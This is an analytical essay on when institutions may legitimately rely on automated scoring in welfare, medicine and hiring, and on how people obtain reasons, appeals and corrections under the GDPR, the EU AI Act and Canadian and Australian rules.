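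Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and the town keeps no record. When a constable orders a resident to pick something up, the resident cannot tell the constable from any other stranger. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, although it meant to.

To meet this duty, the council would have to be able to say which rule it applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people made the important choices. Nobody would have to describe the model's internal workings. The council owes this explanation to Anna, but mainly to the public, because the public authorised it to act.

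Many patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, which seems to count against Lazar. He replies that medicine has three features that are often missing elsewhere: researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. These features can be missing within medicine too. The Swedish breast screening programme has all three, but an insurer that uses a model to predict when rehabilitation should end does not, because it saves money when the patient goes home.

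### Reasons that people can accept

A clear explanation can still rest on a principle that many people reject. Binns, in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason* (2018), argues that institutions owe a justification for their systems' outputs to the people they make decisions about. Because reasonable people disagree about which standards an algorithm should meet, he turns to public reason, which is roughly the idea that those who hold power should justify its use by principles that citizens with different moral and religious views can all accept.

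Public reason would rule out a housing score that favoured members of the mayor's church. It is less help in deciding whether the one vacant place should go to the household in greatest need or the one that would benefit most, because both principles are reasonable. A legislature or council still has to choose between them, and a vendor's data team has no standing to make that choice.

Binns also discusses individual justice, the idea that an institution should judge each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. Anna's case shows its appeal, because the model treated her like other people with similar records and had no field for a daughter who had just moved abroad. An official who reads the doctor's letter also generalises, since she assumes that older people who live alone tend to need help. But she can respond to a fact that the system's designers did not anticipate.

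But officials use this freedom differently. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many agencies with large caseloads have been so inconsistent that claimants face something like roulette. A right to individual judgement helps Anna little if the result depends mostly on which official opens her file.

The law professor Ignacio Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (2026) that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning that links the evidence to their decisions, although AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials received risk scores without the reasons for them.

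An accurate score can support one decision and not another. Suppose 5 per cent of all benefit claims are fraudulent, but 15 per cent of those with a high score are. An agency could defend checking high-scoring claims first, because each check would be three times as likely to find fraud. But it could not defend stopping payments on the ground that these claimants had probably cheated, because 85 of every 100 high-scoring claims are honest.

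### Expertise or abdication

In the United States, disagreement about whether agencies may act on a model's output is also about why agencies have power at all. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, but Congress has delegated a great deal of authority to agencies. The usual justification is that agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to problems that legislators can't work out in advance. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that agencies undermine this justification when they rely on software that their officials don't understand.

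Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how much home care disabled people needed. The new system cut the care of a man with an amputation because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked. They and their partners had also missed errors that the plaintiffs found, and said that in many instances they lacked the expertise to notice them. The court ordered the state to stop using the algorithm.

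The man's case was a clear mistake in Raz's sense, because nobody needed to understand the algorithm to see that losing a foot doesn't reduce a person's need for care. But an official needs the knowledge and the power to act on what she sees.

Calo and Citron distinguish passing cases to software from hiring private contractors, which raises its own problems. A contractor can know the subject, give reasons and adapt to new circumstances. If an agency does none of this and only passes cases to software, Congress might as well buy the software itself.

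Their evidence comes mostly from lawsuits, so they acknowledge that it may overrepresent the worst systems. It may also leave out failures that never reached a court. They partly blame legislators who have left agencies short of money. They don't want agencies to give up technology, but they propose that agencies adopt a tool only if it strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify their power.

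Cary Coglianese, a law professor, is more optimistic. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and Lehr argued that Congress could lawfully authorise agencies to make decisions by algorithm. When Congress delegates power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest, so an algorithm's goal, which must be precise enough to express in mathematics, should qualify. Courts are more suspicious when Congress delegates power to private companies, because companies have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr think this concern doesn't apply to an algorithm, because it has no interests and optimises whatever goal its users specify.

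This argument is convincing only if authorised officials choose the goal, a condition its proponents state themselves. An algorithm has no self-interest, but a vendor that chooses its goal may. In Medicare's approval pilot, the companies that review requests earn more when fewer claims are paid.

In his 2023 chapter, Coglianese compares an AI system to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. An agency could similarly describe the kind of algorithm it uses, state its goal, and show that it meets the goal at least as well as the existing process. On this view, a more accurate system adds to an agency's expertise.

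The comparison works best where someone can later check the result. A food company that doubts a thermometer reading can check it with another thermometer, but no other instrument measures how many hours of care a disabled man needs. Comparing the algorithm with nurses' past decisions would show only how often it agreed with them.

Arkansas would probably have failed Coglianese's test too, since he expects agencies to consider the main design options and validate their systems. He disagrees with Calo and Citron mainly about models that pass every test but that nobody at the agency understands. He would generally accept such a model, while they would worry about what happens when circumstances change. If a new treatment let many patients manage without a carer, for example, officials who didn't know what the model relied on might not realise that it now overstated those patients' needs.

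### What the statute allows

Even if Congress can authorise decisions by algorithm, it might not have done so. Coglianese and Lehr treat whether it has as a separate question from whether it can, and they expect the former to arise more often, because legislators wrote most statutes without algorithms in mind.

Haim asks how the law classifies an algorithm that binds the officials who use it. If it counts as internal guidance, an agency can change it without publishing anything, but if it counts as a legislative rule, the agency must first announce it and invite public comment. A model that officials may depart from only with a written justification fits neither category well.

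Calo and Citron describe how Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. It ended the Medicaid coverage of breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. More accurate software would have applied those limits more reliably, but they would still have been unlawful.

American agencies now have less room to decide for themselves whether a statute lets them treat a model's output as binding. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency has to persuade a judge that its reading is correct. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) write that an Italian AI law of September 2025 confirms that technology supports decisions for which human officials remain responsible. That makes it clear who answers for a decision,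 but an official who only signs the result is responsible in the same sense as one who studied the file.

### Do AI systems erode institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue more broadly that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They say institutions can adapt and remain legitimate because the people in them work together, take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done.

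One reply is that human offices have never been as open or fair as this suggests. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point to well-documented errors and biases in human administration and recommend asking whether an AI tool would do better than the existing process. Officials can't fully explain their own thinking either. Lazar answers that they don't need to. They can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them to decide, and institutions could provide the same information about decisions made with software.

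The comparison with flawed officials addresses complaints about individual decisions, but Hartzog and Silbey also worry about whether an institution can still change. An inconsistent caseworker may notice that the form has no place for a common problem and tell her manager. If the agency replaced all its caseworkers with an accurate model, its decisions might improve at first, but it would lose the people who would have noticed the next problem.

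Still, "death sentence" is too strong. The seed sorters studied by Mayer and colleagues learned to interpret the machine's images and became more useful to their managers. The manufacturer of the US hospital algorithm removed most of its bias after researchers found it. Whether staff keep their expertise seems to depend on whether they still do enough of the work to keep learning from it.

### Medicine: consent and expertise

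In the Swedish trial, a woman whose mammogram scored 9 had it read by one radiologist because of that score. The argument from accuracy is strong in this case because the trial tested the whole procedure. Raz's condition is easy to meet because the woman and the clinic both want to find any cancer. Nearly everyone could accept that aim as a public reason. Calo and Citron's concern about expertise would become serious only if radiologists stopped reading enough scans to judge the software.

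But a doctor's expertise has never been enough to justify treating a competent adult who refuses. Medicine also relies on consent, and the woman can't consent to a procedure she doesn't know about. The clinic therefore has a reason to tell her how it uses the score, though not necessarily to offer her a second reader on request.

Consent matters far more once there is a diagnosis. Suppose a model correctly predicts that surgery would give a patient the best chance of surviving for ten years. She may still prefer a treatment with a lower survival rate and fewer lasting effects. In Raz's terms, this is one of the matters on which deciding for herself is more important than following a better judge, so her preference isn't a mistake that better software could correct.

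### Hiring: freedom to choose

An employer doesn't need the consent of the applicant ranked 400th to prefer someone else, and any consent she gave to the ranking was weak at best. Lazar points out, in discussing online platforms, that consent carries little weight if a person has no reasonable alternative, and an applicant who needs work may have none.

Lazar accepts that power is sometimes easy to justify. A person who doesn't return someone's love has power over them, but she needs nobody's authorisation, because whom she loves is her own business. An employer can make a weaker version of this argument, because the law leaves it largely free to choose whom it hires. Calo and Citron's argument has little force against an employer, since its power to hire wasn't granted on the basis of expertise. The duty Cofone describes, to defend the reasoning behind a decision, falls on courts and agencies.

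Accuracy therefore matters mainly to the employer, which bears the consequences of a bad choice. The applicant's claims are narrower. She can object to discrimination, and she can reasonably complain if the employer tells her it considered her application carefully when nobody opened it.

Her position changes when many employers use the same ranking. Lazar measures power partly by how many people it affects, citing COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. By choosing one measure of fairness over another, the head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence thousands of bail decisions in many places, which only legislators and courts could do before. A vendor whose model determined most shortlists in an industry would have similar influence over who worked there. Each employer's freedom to choose would not justify that influence, because no employer is entitled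 to decide for all the others.

Philosophers have worked out less about what such a company would owe people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) observes that theories of legitimacy have long focused on the state, and finds them badly suited to judging automated decision systems.

### Public services: a mandate in law

The Arkansas case would be harder to judge if the state repaired its algorithm and showed in a careful trial that it allocated care hours better than nurses did. The argument from accuracy would favour using it, and Coglianese would have most of the evidence he asks for. Calo and Citron would want to know whether officials understood the algorithm well enough to catch its next mistake. Lazar and Cofone would expect the state to explain how it got from a person's answers to a number of hours. Binns's individual justice would require someone to consider facts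 that the answers left out.

If the statute required a nurse to assess each person, however, the state could not replace the nurse with the algorithm, even if the algorithm met all these demands. A hospital could adopt an equally good tool because its doctors judged it sound, and an employer could adopt one because it wanted to, but Arkansas would have to ask its legislature to change the law. This might delay a real improvement, and some people would get worse care in the meantime. But it would give disabled residents a chance to object before the change and let voters hold someone responsible afterwards.

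A tool can have a clear legal mandate and still produce wrong results. Australian law bars aged care staff from replacing the tool's decision, which gives the tool a stronger legal position than a score that officials follow only out of habit. But if it places an older person two levels too low, she still goes without the help she needs.

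## How people get reasons, appeal and correction

The older person whom the tool placed two levels too low can still get the right help if someone with the power to fix the mistake finds it. She first has to learn that software classified her and why it gave her that level. Then she has to reach a reviewer who has time to examine the decision properly and the authority to replace it. If a bad rule or a faulty data feed caused the mistake, it will have affected other people too, and the agency needs a way to find them.

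### Finding out

Suppose Anna's council tells her only that an assessment found a low level of need. She will probably assume that someone read her file. If she appeals, she will describe how hard it is to get out of the bath, when she should point out that the records don't include her daughter's unpaid care.

Public bodies often don't disclose how they use software to make decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a study, published by Australia's information commissioner in January 2026, of the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions. Only four agencies disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they did, and none had published a policy on how they used the technology. Some of the others may not have used the power, and so had nothing to disclose.

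In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law on hiring tools. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers from a job applicant's point of view and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since they may not use a tool that meets the city's narrow definition. Each employer judges that for itself, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer has nothing to publish or is ignoring the rules.

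In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city department responsible relied on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The lack of complaints is unsurprising, since applicants can't report a tool they don't know about. The audit shows that the city enforced the law badly, so it remains unclear how much applicants would gain from a notice they actually received.

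### Reasons for one case

In the dispute behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The credit company later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent showed that her credit was very good. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

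An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company owed CK at least her data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

The CJEU chose a different standard, holding that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula, or a description of every step, is not a clear enough explanation. The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to let people contest an automated decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

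The company could not refuse access just because the information was a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the person could see. An Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

Telling people what would have changed the result is useful, but the institution can often choose which change to mention. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 75 points and accepts those with 60 or more. One applicant loses 10 points for an unpaid bill, 8 for having moved recently and 7 for being under 25, which leaves her with 50. The lender can truthfully say that she would have got the loan without the unpaid bill. If she did pay it, she knows which record to correct. But if the bill is real, the explanation omits that she would also have passed without the other two penalties, and the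 one for her age may be unlawful.

In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank that had automatically rejected a man's credit card application and would not tell him why when he asked (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2023). Without reasons specific to his case, he could not meaningfully contest the decision.

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a larger fine, of €492,000, against a financial company. According to the commissioner's notice, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the company had automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications although their credit was good, and did not give them adequate information when they asked for reasons. The legal blog datenschutz notizen describes the company's replies as boilerplate. The company accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably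 because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. The fine gives other lenders a reason to explain rejections better, but it was for the poor explanations and did not itself reverse any of the rejections.

This right is also limited to solely automated decisions, so a company may avoid it by showing that an employee really considered the case. Enforcing it can take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the company gave her no further information. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

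### A reviewer who can change the result

When an institution makes an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the GDPR also lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend or what they must read. If the council gives its reviewer ten minutes, as it gave the first official, the reviewer may also miss the doctor's letter on page nine of Anna's file.

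The reviewer's powers matter as much as the time. A court that reviews the lawfulness of a decision usually sends an unlawful one back to the agency, which may then lawfully reach the same result. A tribunal that reviews the merits can make the decision afresh, which is what Anna needs, but it must still apply the law. If the software's result legally determines the level of help, as it did when Australia introduced its aged care tool, a reviewer can correct the information entered but can't change a rule that gives too little help to someone with Anna's problems.

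The reviewer may also defer to the score, as the first official did. To prevent this, the agency can have a reviewer from another team form an opinion before seeing the score. This takes longer, and it works only if that reviewer doesn't have to justify disagreeing with a colleague more fully than agreeing.

### Correcting the other cases

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5 per cent wrong. Of the 5,000 people wronged, 10 per cent appeal, and 60 per cent of those succeed. The agency corrects 300 errors and leaves 4,700 in place.

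The share of errors that appeals correct is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, here 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 per cent. Even if reviewers corrected every error that was appealed, the share would rise only to 10 per cent, because nobody reviews the other 4,500 cases. With the same reviewers, correcting half of the errors would require 83 per cent of the people the agency wronged to appeal.

An audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Suppose experienced officials redo a random sample of 1,000 decisions without seeing the original results. They should find about 50 errors. They trace 20 of these to the software treating a one-off payment of arrears as monthly income. The agency searches for other files with such a payment and finds 3,000, of which it had decided 2,000 wrongly. It reopens all 3,000, and its officials correct nine in ten of the wrong decisions.

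The table compares the two methods on the assumption that 1 per cent of the 95,000 people with correct decisions also appeal, which adds 950 cases.

| | Files reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors left | Reviews per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,450 | 300 | 4,700 | 4.8 |
| Audit and reopening | 4,000 | 1,800 | 3,200 | 2.2 |

The audit does so well because 40 per cent of the errors have one cause. If the same fault had produced only 100 errors, the sample would probably have contained one of them, and nobody would have noticed a pattern. Appeals are better at finding one-off mistakes, such as two people's files getting mixed up.

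Appeals can also reveal a shared fault if the agency records why each one succeeded. In the example, about 120 of the 300 successful appeals would involve arrears, which should be enough to prompt a search. This works only if the people affected by the fault appeal about as often as others do. They may appeal less often if most of them are ill or can't read the letter.

Australia's government eventually corrected Robodebt by cancelling every debt that relied on averaging. Individual complaints usually achieve less. When the Austrian regulator ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 over the energy contract refused within a minute, its ban covered only the complainant's data, datenschutz notizen reports, so other customers would have had to complain themselves. The privacy organisation noyb has tried to overcome this limit by coordinating requests from 2,440 people to another credit agency,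 CRIF, and comparing the more than 40,000 query records they received. The comparison may show how the agency treats different groups, which is hard to see from one person's score.

Reopening cases is harder when an agency has ranked people for something scarce. If a household was wrongly denied a home, another family may now be living in it. The agency can offer the next vacant home, but someone else will then wait longer. An employer that has filled the post can offer a wronged applicant only money or a chance at another job.

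### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR because its duties also apply when a person makes the final decision. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), an institution that uses a high-risk system must arrange competent human oversight, tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them, and keep logs for at least six months. *Article 86* (European Commission) sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

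Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a European Union amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The amendment applies to the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which set out how systems are classified as high-risk, the requirements they must meet, and the duties of the companies that supply them and the institutions that use them. These sections include the rules on human oversight, notice and logs. The right to an explanation is in the ninth chapter, and *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, confirms that the postponement is limited to the third.

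| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Explanation on request, for listed uses such as recruitment, public benefits and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight, notice and logs for the same uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight and logs for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation now applies, but it may not help anyone yet. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that a tool that ranks job applicants is already covered, because the article creating the right refers directly to the Act's list of uses.

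The treatment of older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the postponed rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today is in that position. Read literally, this provision also excludes the right to an explanation, so a rejected applicant could not rely on that right against an employer whose software stays the same. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged hiring tool after 2027. Public authorities have until 2030 to comply. Lawmakers did not postpone the right to an explanation itself, and a court may eventually have to decide whether they meant to limit it this much.

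A person who wants to complain may also have no authority to complain to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that, a year after the deadline, several countries had still not appointed the authorities meant to supervise some of these systems.

Patients get less from the right to an explanation than applicants or claimants do. The right covers only the listed uses, which include emergency triage but not diagnostic software in general. If software sent a woman's mammogram to one radiologist instead of two, she would have to rely on the GDPR or on medical law.

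### Canada and Australia

Canada placed similar requirements on its own government earlier, through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The directive covers software that assists federal officials as well as software that replaces them. A department must complete the impact questionnaire described above, publish the result, and give people notice, a meaningful explanation of the decision and information on how to challenge it. The requirements become stricter as the impact level rises. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

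The directive's approach saves effort on minor decisions, but the department assesses its own system. In the most serious cases, its main safeguard is a human decision, although people often follow software's advice. Because the directive is government policy and not a statute, a refused applicant has less to rely on in court. Published documents about the visa triage system did little to help applicants, many of whom still had to guess why they were waiting.

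Australia has no general rules of this kind yet. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), from the Attorney-General's Department, records a consultation that ended in January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. In 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework.

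The independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), on 7 September 2026. It would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, require that humans oversee high-risk cases and can override the decisions, and create a fast right to review. The bill covers most of what Anna would need, but she would still have to discover the mistake herself before asking for a review. It is unlikely to pass without the support of the government, which has a majority in the lower house.

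Meanwhile, the government has moved towards more automation in disability insurance. Its 2026 bill on the scheme would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a judgement, iTnews reports. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions would become harder to review. If a general framework had come first, the bill would have had to meet its standards. Without one, each scheme gets its own safeguards, usually after something has gone wrong.

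### What the institution must keep

If a form says "refused" above a signature, a later reviewer can't tell from it whether the official or the software decided Anna's case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight under the AI Act, and that an institution needs to show who the reviewer was, what they could decide, what should prompt them to step in, and where a difficult case goes next.

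For a single case, the file should contain:

- the score and any explanation exactly as the official saw them, with the version of the model and the cut-off in use that day;
- the data that went into the score and where each item came from;
- any opinion the official recorded before seeing the score;
- which documents the official opened, and when;
- the final decision, the reasons for it, and whether the official had the power to decide otherwise;
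- the result of any appeal and the cause of any error.

Anna's file would then show that the score appeared at 2.03, the official approved the refusal at 2.13, and nobody opened the doctor's letter. If the official had read the letter and written down why it made no difference, Anna could challenge that reason.

Records of this kind can be misleading. An official can leave a letter open without reading it, and staff who know that a computer is timing them may click through every page. A single file also can't show whether the official would have reached the same view without the AI recommendation. To find that out, the agency has to compare many files, as the hospital did in the triage example.

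The AI Act requires institutions to keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short. If Anna appeals in the fifth month and the council replies in the eighth, it may have deleted the logs that would serve as evidence. Keeping detailed files for years is also risky because they contain medical and financial information. A sensible rule would tie the retention period to the time limit for appeals and stop deletion once someone has appealed.

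### The case against heavy procedure

Reasons, appeals and corrections all take money and staff time. If writing reasons takes ten minutes per decision, an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year needs nearly 17,000 hours for it, the work of about ten full-time staff. If the agency has 50 officials who each decide 2,000 cases a year and it can't hire more, moving ten of them to writing reasons would leave 20,000 people a year without a decision. If it refused 30,000 people a year and wrote individual reasons only for them, it would need about three officials for the work.

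Similar concerns helped to delay the AI Act. The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, which would have made the duties much more expensive to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. The duties will be just as heavy in December 2027, and if they are about right, applicants and claimants have lost 16 months of protection.

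Explanations can also placate people without helping them. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), a researcher asked people using a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a hurry, and 93 per cent if she said she had to make copies, which is an empty reason. But when she had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. Losing home care matters far more than waiting at a photocopier, so a letter with an empty reason may not satisfy many people. It may still discourage those who are unsure whether they have a case from appealing. An agency could find out by checking whether people with strong cases appeal more often after receiving its letters than people with weak cases do, but not by asking them whether the letters were helpful.

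In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three things American courts weigh when deciding how much procedure the government owes someone: what the person stands to lose; the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure; and the burden the extra procedure would place on the government. Under this test, someone refused a €10 phone contract needs only a short, accurate reason and a quick way to correct the data. Refusing Anna home care justifies having a person read the whole file, preferably before the refusal takes effect.

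The test can go wrong when a court underestimates the harm of waiting. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a hearing, and the court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because he would receive back payments if he won. A dissenting judge pointed out that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure, and that he, his wife and their children had been sleeping in one bed. Continuing payments during an appeal would protect people in his position without any new forms, though an agency would not always get the money back from those who lost.
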